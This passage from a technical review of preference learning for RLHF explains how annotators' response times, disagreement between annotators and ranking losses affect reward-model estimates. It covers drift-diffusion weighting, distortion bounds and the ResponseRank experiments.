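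The first experiment used linear rewards with 5 or 10 features. The options were placed at random on a sphere of radius 1, and θ was drawn at random at several lengths, with ten datasets for each length. A three-layer neural network produced the estimate t̂. The error of the choice-only fit rose quickly as θ got longer, and the orthogonal loss had the smallest error of the three methods.

In the second experiment, the true reward functions were random neural networks with ten inputs. For each training size, the researchers drew three of these networks and trained each reward model four times, then tested it on 3,000 new comparisons. The orthogonal loss again performed better than the other two losses.

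They repeated a version of this test with 2,000 comparisons and an unknown boundary. The table gives results for three of the eleven boundaries. Regret is the reward lost when the fitted function picks the worse option.

| Boundary b | Measure | Choices only | Uncorrected loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mean squared error | 13.10 | 10.30 | 9.26 |
| 1.5 | Mean squared error | 18.41 | 12.30 | 9.75 |
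| 2.5 | Mean squared error | 20.19 | 13.15 | 10.14 |
| 0.5 | Regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | Regret | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | Regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

The orthogonal loss reduced the mean squared error by 29% at the lowest boundary and 50% at the highest. It reduced regret by less, 15% to 18% in these rows, and the uncorrected loss reduced it by nearly as much. So using response times accounts for most of the improvement in decisions, while the correction mainly improves the estimated size of the rewards. Regret is also the safer comparison, because choices alone determine bv while the ratio determines v/b, and the paper doesn't explain how the fits were put on one scale before measuring their squared errors.

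The third experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that several models generated from text prompts. The researchers treated PickScore, an existing model that scores such images, as the true reward function. For each pair of images, they simulated a choice and a response time with a drift equal to the difference in PickScore. They then used CLIP, a network trained on images and text, to convert the prompts and images into lists of 1,024 numbers, and fitted a four-layer network to the simulated answers. On 10,000 test pairs, the orthogonal loss gave lower squared error and regret than the other two losses.

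This test uses real images and prompts but simulated annotators. The test shows that a neural reward model can benefit from response times when the features are realistic and the DDM is exactly right. A test with human response times would need a dataset that records them, and the standard preference datasets for language models don't (Echenique and colleagues, 2026).

Sawarni and colleagues also sketch a way to use response times without a separate reward model, but leave it to future work. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on choices, treating the change in a response's log-probability from the original model as its reward. A developer could train one model this way, use it to supply ĝ and t̂, and then train a second with the orthogonal loss.

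### What the two methods do with differences between annotators

The theory of Echenique and colleagues has a single set of weights and a single boundary. In their experiment, they accounted for differences between people by fitting a separate model to each person. This is practical when everyone answers 100 questions, but someone who answers only three doesn't provide enough data.

Sawarni and colleagues also assume one reward function, but suggest that its inputs can include whatever distinguishes the annotators. The function is then r(x, a), where a describes the annotator, for example by profession or age, so two people can prefer different options under the same function. The model can use answers from similar annotators to help estimate the preferences of people who gave few answers, and can make predictions for someone new whose description is known.

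Adding the annotator's description to a linear reward as extra features has no effect, because the description is the same for both options and cancels in ψ. The developer has to add products of option features and annotator features instead. For example, multiplying accuracy by an indicator for programmers lets programmers give accuracy a different weight. A neural network that receives the option and the description together can learn such products itself.

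Descriptions of annotators help only if they capture what the annotators disagree about. They also don't separate strength of preference from caution, so if programmers have a higher boundary, the model underestimates how strong their preferences are.

An anonymous dataset may contain no descriptions of its annotators. If annotators with the same boundary then disagree about a comparison, E[Z]/E[T] averages their individual ratios, weighted by their mean response times. Annotators with the weakest preferences take the longest to answer on average, so they have the most influence.

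## Recovering the average preference of anonymous annotators who disagree

Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between x and y, and each person answers once, anonymously. Of these, 70% mildly prefer x (drift +1) and 30% strongly prefer y (drift −4). The population-average reward favours y, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The table shows how the two groups behave if everyone has b = 1/2.

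| Group | Share | Drift v | Chance of choosing x | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer x | 70% | +1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| Strongly prefer y | 30% | −4 | 2% | 0.121 |

About 52% of all the answers are x. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives x a reward advantage of 0.07, which has the wrong sign. Collecting more answers makes the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

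This happens because an annotator's average choice is tanh(bv), which flattens out as preferences get stronger. It is 0.46 for people who mildly prefer x and −0.96 for those who strongly prefer y, so a preference four times as strong moves the average choice only about twice as far. If the average choice were proportional to the drift, averaging the answers would give the population-average reward up to scale, without response times.

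### What a single Bradley–Terry reward converges to

With two options, the fitted reward is higher for the one chosen more often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more than two, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function flexible enough to give each option any value.

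The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the information out is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who need it. Including it therefore has the higher average reward, even though leaving it out has the higher Borda count.

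The fitted reward can also rank two responses in the opposite order from both the average reward and the majority's choice. Suppose a system can give a full answer, a brief answer or a joke. For 99% of annotators, the brief answer is worth 5 units of reward less than the full one, and the joke 6 units less. The other 1% value the joke at 6 units more than either alternative. With b = 1/2, 72% of annotators would choose the brief answer over the joke, and its average reward is 0.93 higher. If the developer compares the brief answer and the joke with the full answer but almost never with each other, the joke wins 1.24% of its comparisons and the brief answer 1.16%, because the few people who love the joke almost always choose it. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks the joke above the brief answer.

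This ranking would do no harm if the model could always give the full answer, but RLHF's penalty for changing the model too much can prevent that. If the original model almost never gives full answers, training mostly shifts it from brief answers to jokes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to the choices of annotators who disagree can still rank options in the same order as the average reward. This holds if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some options than others, or when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons alone. In their model, annotators always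 choose the option they prefer, so a weak preference has the same effect on the data as a strong one.

Conflicting instructions can have the same effect as conflicting tastes. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. The model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful response higher than a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness.

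They then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13% in the best case, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This helps identify responses that people disagree about and avoid the riskiest ones, but it does not recover the average reward, because the impossibility result still applies.

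### How much average reward the choices can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can be when a developer has unlimited data on annotators' choices but no response times. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method selects, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best option for the population on average, while a distortion of 2 means that it can end up with half the achievable utility.

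Their annotators follow individual Bradley–Terry models. Each person gives every option a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The constant β is therefore the largest possible difference in reward on the Bradley–Terry scale, and corresponds to 2b in the DDM if the drift is the difference in utility. If each annotator answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

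(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which equals b/tanh(b) when β = 2b. The table gives the bound for different values of β, along with how consistently someone with the strongest possible preference would choose.

| β | Consistency of the strongest preference | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2.9 | 95% | 1.64 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 3.46 |

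The proof constructs a population whose answers contain no useful information. One of many options is special. A small minority gives the special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives the special option 0 and every other option a small utility. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits exactly 50/50. For β = 4.6 and a small utility of 0.01, a minority of 2.3% produces this split. The special option then has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the average of 0.0098 for each of the others. But if the developer shuffled the names of the options, the data would look the same, so any method can only guess which one is special.

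The bound applies to every method given one choice per person. If people answer several comparisons each, a sufficiently elaborate method might identify the special option from the pattern in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and other common methods would still fail.

RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the lower bound for any method. If the model must also stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, for reasons like those in the joke example. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound exactly, with or without that restriction. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mix, rather than fitting a reward. This limits the damage from disagreement but can't undo it, and in the example with 70% and 30%,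 Nash learning without the restriction would also choose x.

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. But these cases show that a better algorithm can't solve the whole problem, because the choices lack the necessary information.

### Why each choice must stay with its response time

One way to use response times is to divide the average choice by the average time. This works well when annotators agree, but it can give the wrong sign when they disagree. In the example, the average choice is 0.034 and the average time is 0.198, so the ratio is 0.17. Multiplying by b gives an estimated drift of +0.09, but the true average is −0.5. The average choice already has the wrong sign, and dividing it by a positive time can't change that.

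The averages leave out which answers were fast. The two populations in the table below have exactly the same share of x answers. Their response times also have the same overall distribution, because that distribution depends only on how strong people's preferences are, and in both populations 70% of people have a preference of strength 1 and 30% have one of strength 4. All values are for b = 1/2.

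| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts | 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | 7.4% at +1, 62.6% at −1, 30% at +4 |
| Share of x answers | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Mean time, all answers | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Mean time, x answers | 0.230 | 0.168 |
| Mean time, y answers | 0.164 | 0.230 |
| Average drift | −0.5 | +0.65 |

Population A is the original example. A developer who stored the choices and response times in separate files, in different orders, could not tell the two populations apart. Matching each time to its choice shows that the y answers are faster in population A, so the people who prefer y tend to have stronger preferences.

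Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, make a more general version of this argument for economics, without the DDM. In their basic model, a person's preference determines both the answer and the time exactly, and stronger preferences always produce faster answers. Choices alone then reveal only how many people prefer each answer, which doesn't determine the average preference. Response times reveal the whole distribution of preferences, including its average, if the researcher also knows how long people take to answer at each strength of preference. For example, if people with a strength of 4 take 0.12 units of time, then the fraction of annotators who choose y within 0.12 units is the fraction whose drift is −4 or below. Repeating this for every time and both answers gives the full distribution.

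They tested a related method on an experiment in which different default options pushed people towards different choices. They used the choices and response times under the two defaults to predict how many people truly preferred each option. The prediction was very accurate when they checked it against a version of the experiment with no default. This supports the idea that response times carry information about a population's preferences, although the method predicted how many people preferred each option, not the average strength of their preferences.

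Benkert and colleagues also warn that some choices are fast because they are simple. Anyone can quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without the dollar, even though the extra dollar isn't a strong reason to prefer it.

The DDM adds another difficulty because a drift of 4 can produce different response times. Each anonymous annotator gives only one answer, so a developer can't infer that person's drift.

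### Giving each answer a weight

In their 2026 paper, Echenique and colleagues give up on estimating any individual's drift accurately. They convert each answer into a very noisy estimate whose errors average out across people. The estimate is Z·w_b(T), where w_b is a weight that depends on the response time and the boundary. It satisfies

E[Z·w_b(T)] = v

for a person with drift v, whatever v is. For a population, the average of Z·w_b(T) therefore approaches the average drift. The developer doesn't need to know how preferences are distributed or how many annotator types there are.

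To find the weight, recall that the answer and the time are independent in the DDM once v and b are fixed. The mean of Z·w_b(T) is then tanh(bv) times the mean of w_b(T), so the weight must satisfy

E[w_b(T)] = v / tanh(bv).

To correct the flattening, the weight must be larger on average for annotators with stronger preferences, by exactly the factor by which tanh shrinks those preferences.

The density of the response time is f0(t)·cosh(bv)·exp(−v²t/2), where f0 is the density for an indifferent person. Substituting it and dividing both sides by cosh(bv) gives

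∫ w_b(t)·f0(t)·exp(−v²t/2) dt = v / sinh(bv),

where sinh(u) = (e^u − e^(−u))/2. The left side is the Laplace transform of w_b(t)·f0(t), evaluated at v²/2. A Laplace transform determines the function it came from, so there is only one smooth weight that works, and inverting the transform finds it. The inversion is easier after writing 1/sinh(u) as the sum 2(e^(−u) + e^(−3u) + e^(−5u) + …), because each term has a known inverse. Dividing the result by the series for f0(t) gives

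w_b(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1)·exp(−c_k²/(2t)) / Σ (−1)^k·c_k·exp(−c_k²/(2t)),

where c_k = (2k + 1)b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The terms shrink so quickly that a computer needs only a few of them at ordinary response times.

For b = 1.25, an indifferent person takes 1.56 units of time on average. The weight is about 11.7 for an answer after 0.1 units, 1.70 after 0.5 and 0.044 after 2. An answer after 0.1 units counts nearly seven times as much as one after 0.5, and an answer after 2 barely counts. The weight is always positive, so every answer counts in favour of the option the person chose.

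When the response time t is well below b², only the first term of each sum matters, and the weight is very close to b/t − 1/b. Using b/t alone would give b times the individual ratio Z/T, whose average is too large. The exact weight removes this bias, mostly by subtracting 1/b.

In the original example, where b = 1/2, the average weight is 2.16 for people with a drift of +1 and 4.15 for people with a drift of −4. Multiplying these weights by the groups' average choices, 0.462 and −0.964, gives the correct drifts of +1 and −4. A developer who can't see the groups finds an average weight of 2.18 for x answers and 3.38 for y answers. Since 51.7% of answers are for x and 48.3% are for y, the estimated average drift is 0.517 × 2.18 − 0.483 × 3.38, or about −0.5.

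The weighted estimate is noisier than the choice-only estimate. In this example, a single value of Z·w_b(T) has a standard deviation of about 4.4, almost nine times the size of the average that the developer wants to find. The developer needs about 300 annotators for the estimate to typically be two standard errors below zero. If every annotator were indifferent, the weighted estimate would need about 3.2 times as many answers as the choice-only estimate for the same precision. A developer who has good reason to think that the annotators agree should use one of the methods for a shared reward function.

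Using response times also lets people gain influence by answering quickly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count already gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With response times, they could also do so by pretending to feel strongly.

### Estimating the boundary from the fastest answers

The weight depends on b, which the developer usually doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues assume that all annotators have the same boundary and estimate it from the response times alone.

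The estimate uses L(λ), the average of e^(−λT) over all the answers, where T is the response time. When λ is large, e^(−λT) is close to zero unless T is very short, so L(λ) measures how common extremely fast answers are. A person answers that fast only if their evidence covers the whole distance b to the boundary almost at once. This depends mainly on chance and on b, and very little on the drift, because drift needs time to have an effect. The method can therefore recover b from people whose drifts all differ.

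For one person, the mean of e^(−λT) is cosh(bv)/cosh(b√(v² + 2λ)). Averaging over the population and taking logarithms gives, for large λ,

log L(λ) ≈ −b√(2λ) + log(2C),

where C is the population average of cosh(bv). The simplest estimate of b is therefore −log L(λ)/√(2λ). It is correct in the limit, but the unknown constant log(2C) leaves an error that shrinks only like 1/√λ.

Measuring L at a second value, 4λ, removes the constant. Quadrupling λ doubles the square root, so log L(4λ) ≈ −2b√(2λ) + log(2C). Subtracting one expression from the other gives

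b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

The remaining error shrinks like 1/λ. Numerical analysts call this trick Richardson extrapolation.

The developer can't choose an enormous λ, because the estimate would then depend on a handful of the fastest answers. The proof requires √λ to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of answers n, and the experiments use λ = (log n)^(3/2). With 10,000 answers, λ is about 28. In the original example, the simple formula then gives a boundary of 0.36 even without sampling noise, while the two-value formula gives 0.48. The true value is 0.5, so the correction removes most of the error. Removing the rest takes a lot of data because λ grows so slowly, and Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary estimate converges more slowly than the drift estimate.

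This step is also the most sensitive to departures from the DDM, because it relies on the fastest answers. Unequal boundaries, non-decision time and careless clicking can all make it inaccurate.

### From one question to a reward function

So far everyone has answered the same question. In a real dataset, each annotator i usually sees a different comparison, with feature difference ψ_i, and has their own weights θ_i. The drift is then θ_i·ψ_i, and the aim is to find the population average of θ_i.

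The procedure has three steps.

1. Estimate b from all the response times.
2. Convert each answer to a number, v̂_i = Z_i·w_b(T_i), using the estimated boundary.
3. Run an ordinary least-squares regression of these numbers on the feature differences.

The regression gives the weights

θ̂ = (Σ ψ_i ψ_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ ψ_i v̂_i.

The regression works because v̂_i equals θ_i·ψ_i on average. The noise in a person's answer and the difference between that person's weights and the average both act as errors, which cancel in a large sample. Echenique and colleagues prove that θ̂ converges to the average weights even if every annotator answers only once and b is unknown.

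The cancellation requires people's preferences to be unrelated to the comparisons they receive, which random assignment guarantees. If a chatbot's users instead rate responses to their own prompts, programmers will judge most of the responses about code, and the weights on features that matter for code will mainly reflect what programmers want.

If the options have bounded features and the assumptions hold, choosing the option with the highest estimated reward has a distortion of 1 in the limit. Response times make the special option detectable in the population that produced the lower bound for choices. Every comparison with that option splits evenly, but the minority who love it choose it noticeably faster than the majority reject it.

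Distortion compares the result with the highest average utility, and people may reasonably object to that target. In the original example, maximizing average utility lets 30% of annotators overrule the other 70%. That seems right when the minority are students who need financial aid, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. An average also makes sense only if a drift of 4 means the same thing for different people, which the method assumes by giving everyone the same boundary and noise.

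The weight does not require a linear reward. A developer could train a neural network to predict v̂_i from the two options, because the function with the smallest squared error gives the average drift for each pair. Echenique and colleagues leave training language models with these values to future work.

### Results with simulated annotators

Echenique and colleagues first simulated a single question with b = 1.25 and an average drift of 0.25. Individual drifts followed either a uniform or a skewed distribution, both with a range of 1 unit. They compared their estimator with a Bradley–Terry fit on 1,000 to a million answers, repeating each simulation 50 times. They gave the Bradley–Terry fit the true boundary, which their own method had to estimate.

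As the dataset grew, the new estimator's error kept shrinking, while the Bradley–Terry fit's error stopped falling. Having to estimate the boundary made the results only moderately worse than knowing it.

For the uniform distribution, we calculate that the Bradley–Terry estimate converges to 0.223 instead of 0.25, which is 11% too low but has the right sign. By the same formulas, the weights should give the response-time estimate a larger mean squared error than the choice-only estimate below about 2,000 answers, even if the developer already knows b. Response times therefore help in this setting when the dataset is large and the remaining error is mostly bias.

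The second set of simulations uses four features, with average weights of 0.25, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.30. Individual weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, which means many annotators disagree with the average about the sign of a feature's weight. The simulations cover four distributions for the weights and up to ten million answers. With all four distributions, the Bradley–Terry error levels off but the new estimator's error does not.

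These tests confirm that the estimator works when the DDM is exactly right, but they probably understate how much disagreement can matter for decisions. People vary by the same amount on all four features, so the Bradley–Terry fit should shrink the four weights by similar proportions. It would then get the size of the rewards wrong but still rank most pairs correctly. A simulation with a small minority who have strong preferences would better test whether response times change which option wins.

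### Results on choices between money now and money later

The only test on human answers uses data that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Each question offered a sum between $0.50 and $9.50 today or $10 after a delay of one day to one year. Echenique and colleagues fitted one model per person to these data in their 2025 paper. The 2026 paper instead pools the answers and hides who gave them. Removing incomplete trials and two people who always made the same kind of choice left 13,793 answers from 98 participants.

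The two features of each comparison are the extra money from waiting and the length of the delay, both scaled to at most 1 in size. The participants' true average weights are unknown, so the researchers constructed a target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and averaging the 98 sets of weights. They then drew samples of 100 to 5,000 anonymous answers and measured how close each method's estimate came to the target.

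The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. With 5,000 answers, the new estimator reached about 0.998. The Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The new estimator was also closer to the target at nearly every smaller sample size.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is very small. A cosine similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees from the target, and 0.993 to 0.994 corresponds to 6.3 to 6.8 degrees. If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, the two methods would rank about 2% and 3.6% of pairs differently from the target. Disagreement made the ordinary fit only slightly less accurate here, so response times had little error to correct.

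The target is also questionable because it averages separate Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices, which gives cautious people too much influence. Some participants were so consistent that their fitted weights would have been infinite without the penalty the researchers added. That penalty largely determines how much these participants, who may have the strongest preferences, contribute to the average. An estimate closer to this target is therefore not necessarily closer to the population-average reward.

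The comparison also changes both the data and the fitting method. The new estimator uses response times and least squares, while the baseline uses choices and logistic regression with the same kind of penalty. This penalty can itself alter the direction of the weights. A least-squares fit to the choices alone would show how much of the improvement comes from the response times.

Finally, the estimator used the recorded times without removing non-decision time, which tends to make the boundary estimate too high. When the boundary is too high, the weight is roughly proportional to 1/T. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for giving fast answers more influence than for the exact formula. Echenique and colleagues say that the DDM only approximates how people make such choices, and they present the result as evidence that response times contain information about the direction of the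 average preference.

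## Ranking response times within each annotator

The methods described so far convert response times into preference strength with a formula, usually one from the drift-diffusion model. In ResponseRank, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the times. They assume that within a stratum, such as one annotator's answers, a faster answer usually means a stronger preference. They don't assume anything about how much faster a stronger preference makes an answer.

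If the DDM is correct, this assumption holds on average. For any fixed boundary, the mean response time falls as the preference gets stronger, so the order of an annotator's times is informative whether the annotator is cautious or hasty. A constant non-decision time doesn't change this order, because it adds the same amount to all of that annotator's times.

### From response times to a ranking

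ResponseRank ranks comparisons by the strength of the preference, and fits a reward function to the rankings.

1. Group the comparisons into strata, for example one per annotator.
2. In each comparison, put the option that the annotator chose first.
3. Sort each stratum from the fastest answer to the slowest.
4. Add an artificial item, the anchor, to the end of each ranking and fix its score at 0.
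5. Fit a reward function whose differences make these rankings as probable as possible.

The score of comparison j is the predicted reward of the chosen option minus that of the other option, s_j = Z_j·(r(x_j) − r(y_j)). It is positive when the reward function agrees with the annotator's choice. The fit favours positive scores because every comparison ranks above the anchor, and it favours larger scores for faster answers because they rank above slower ones.

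The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which builds the ranking from the top by drawing one item at a time. At each draw, an item's chance is proportional to e raised to its score. The anchor contributes e⁰ = 1, so the probability of a ranking of k comparisons is the product, for j from 1 to k, of

e^(s_j) / (e^(s_j) + e^(s_(j+1)) + … + e^(s_k) + 1).

Suppose an annotator answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.9 seconds, and a reward function gives the chosen options advantages of 2, 1 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and the probability of the ranking is

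7.39/12.76 × 2.72/5.37 × 1.65/2.65 = 0.579 × 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.18.

A second reward function reverses the advantages, with 0.5 for the fastest answer and 2 for the slowest. The Bradley–Terry model gives the choices the same likelihood under both functions, σ(2)·σ(1)·σ(0.5) = 0.40. The probability of the ranking is only 0.03 under the second function, so training on rankings favours the first.

If a stratum contains a single comparison, the product has only one factor, e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. A developer can therefore put each answer without a usable time in its own stratum and train on it together with the timed answers. Stratifying by annotator also creates a stratum of one for each annotator who answers only once. If all the annotators are anonymous and give one answer each, ResponseRank becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

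Some rankings have to be split, because answers with the same time must go into different rankings and each ranking must fit into a single training batch. Longer rankings contain more information about preference strength, but they also cause more error when the order is wrong.

### What the order can determine

The order of the differences constrains their sizes. If someone prefers x to y more strongly than y to z, then the reward of y must be closer to z's than to x's. Many such constraints together allow little variation in the rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Suppes and Winet, which shows that the complete order of the differences determines the reward function up to its scale and zero point if the set of options is rich enough.

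Real response times give a noisy order. ResponseRank doesn't require a formula for the times, but its loss assumes a particular level of noise in that order. For two comparisons with differences of 6 and 3, the Plackett–Luce model gives the stronger preference a 95% chance of ranking first, because σ(6 − 3) = 0.95. Under the DDM with b = 1/2, we calculate that the answer with a drift of 6 is faster only 72% of the time. For drifts of 3 and 1, the figures are 88% under Plackett–Luce and 64% under the DDM. If annotators follow the DDM, the ranking loss will therefore tend to pull the estimated differences closer together than they should be.

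### The Pearson Distance Correlation

Accuracy measures whether a reward function predicts the right choice, but not how well it predicts the strength of the preference. Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure this. The PDC is the Pearson correlation, over randomly drawn pairs of options, between the true distance |r(x) − r(y)| and the predicted distance |r̂(x) − r̂(y)|, where r̂ is the learned reward function. It is 1 when the predicted distances are an increasing linear function of the true ones. Changing the scale or zero point of the rewards doesn't affect it.

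For example, suppose three options have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and a model predicts 0, 1 and 2. The true distances between pairs of options are 1, 3 and 4, and the predicted distances are 1, 1 and 2. Their correlation is 0.76. The model orders the options correctly but underestimates the gap between the second and third.

Kaufmann and colleagues treat a PDC clearly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned something about distances. The example suggests more caution, because a model that had learned only the order of the options and spaced them evenly would make the same predictions. The PDC also ignores direction. A reward function with the sign of every reward reversed has a PDC of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy, which is how Kaufmann and colleagues use it.

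Calculating the PDC requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations. One suggestion for real data is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to a large dataset and treat its rewards as the true ones when testing methods on smaller samples.

### Tests with simulated response times

The first experiments use simulated annotators. Each option has 20 random attributes, and a random neural network determines its true reward. In each of 100 runs, Kaufmann and colleagues trained small networks on 50 comparisons and tested them on 200 more. They generated the choices and response times in three ways. In the deterministic version, annotators always choose the better option and their times follow an exact formula. In the Bradley–Terry version, choices and times are both noisy. In the last version, both come from the DDM. Annotators choose the worse option about 8% of the time in the two noisy versions.

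To imitate differences in speed, they assigned the comparisons at random to five strata and multiplied all the times in each stratum by a random number. By our calculation, this multiplier is above 4 for about one stratum in five and below 1/2 for one in eight. The table shows the average accuracy, with the PDC in brackets.

| Training method | Deterministic | Bradley–Terry | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
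| Choices only | 77.7% (0.53) | 76.9% (0.53) | 76.3% (0.50) |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% (0.67) | 80.8% (0.68) | 77.7% (0.56) |
| ResponseRank without strata | 73.3% (0.42) | 71.0% (0.38) | 69.9% (0.33) |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0% (0.27) | 67.3% (0.26) | 67.2% (0.23) |
| Regression with a fixed time formula | 64.2% (0.23) | 64.8% (0.24) | 71.4% (0.37) |

ResponseRank did best in every column, though by only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy under the DDM, where the times are noisiest. It matched the choice-only model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. The 83% was under the DDM, where ResponseRank would need about eight fewer comparisons than a choice-only model trained on 50.

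Strata turned out to be essential because annotators' speeds differ so much that a ranking of everyone's times mostly reflects which annotator answered. The article describes the version without strata as slightly better than the choice-only baseline, but that version's reported averages are 4 to 6 points below the baseline's.

Randomly shuffling the times reduced accuracy to about 9 points below that of the choice-only model. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, since accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. For a developer, though, it means that using uninformative times is worse than using none. A random order contains no information about which preferences are stronger, so training on it pushes the differences within each ranking towards the same value.

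The regression in the last row assumes that everyone's response times follow one exact formula, the same one used in the first two simulations. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed the speed differences, this regression reached 83.2% in the deterministic version and 81.8% in the Bradley–Terry version, about a point better than ResponseRank. With speed differences, it scored lowest in both columns. Stratifying did not worsen the results when everyone was equally fast, so it is a sensible precaution if each annotator has answered enough comparisons.

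The baselines don't include the DDM-based losses of Echenique and colleagues or Sawarni and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the DDM's information ResponseRank discards, or whether a DDM fit with a separate boundary for each annotator would do better.

### Recorded human times in a language dataset

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested recorded response times, using MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. Its 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair. They could declare a tie, or say that one response was slightly or clearly better. The dataset also records how long each annotation took.

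The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about eight billion parameters, as a reward model, using one randomly selected annotation per pair. They repeated each experiment 30 times. The versions of ResponseRank differ in the signal used to order the comparisons. The table gives their scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2. Both benchmarks use prompts and responses from outside MultiPref.

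| Signal of strength | Comparisons ranked together | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | none | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Random order | random pairs | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Recorded response time | same annotator, similar text length | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | same annotator | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | any | 80.0% | 55.6% |

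With recorded times, ResponseRank scored about five points below Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, and no better than with a random order. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, ResponseRank reached 72.4% with recorded times and 72.2% with a random order, compared with 70.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained for three passes through the data. A Bradley–Terry model trained for two passes reached 74.2%. ResponseRank's small gain on MultiPref therefore probably comes from reduced overfitting, not from information in the times.

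Within an annotator's answers, the typical rank correlation between response time and text length was 0.47, but the correlation between response time and agreement among the four annotators was only −0.08. The latter weakened to −0.05 when answers were also grouped by text length. Longer texts take longer to judge and also produce slightly less agreement, so text length accounted for part of the already weak link between time and agreement.

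Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation procedure is to blame. MultiPref's recorded time includes the choice as well as the time annotators spent rating how strong their preference was, comparing the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and writing justifications. An annotator with a strong opinion may have spent longer explaining it. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that times are uninformative whenever people have to read and judge long texts. Agreement among four people is also an imperfect measure of one person's strength of preference. A better test would record the time of the choice alone and compare it with the strength that the same annotator states.

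### Agreement as a signal of strength

ResponseRank's main result for language models, an improvement of 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, used agreement between annotators rather than response times. To measure agreement, Kaufmann and colleagues count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, add up the votes for the favoured response, subtract the votes for the other, and divide by the number of annotators. If three annotators clearly prefer x and one slightly prefers y, the agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. They did not use strata, because an agreement score has the same meaning for every pair.

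Using agreement, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But calculating agreement takes four judgements per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model used only one, so ResponseRank needed about 2.8 times as many judgements. Agreement is useful for datasets that already contain repeated judgements, but less useful for saving annotators' time.

The extra judgements don't seem to explain the whole improvement. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model to predict the average opinion of the four annotators, its RewardBench 2 score was 0.4 points lower than with single choices. Using the agreement score as the target probability raised it by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The ranking loss made better use of the same information, but it depended on clean data. When the researchers shuffled half the agreement scores, the version with full-length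 rankings fell below Bradley–Terry, while the version with rankings of two comparisons declined much less. This is why they used rankings of two for the response times.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's preference is weak. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in MultiPref and found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs, not counting those where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% of pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Most disagreements came from differences in taste, such as how long or technical an answer should be, or from prompts with several reasonable interpretations.

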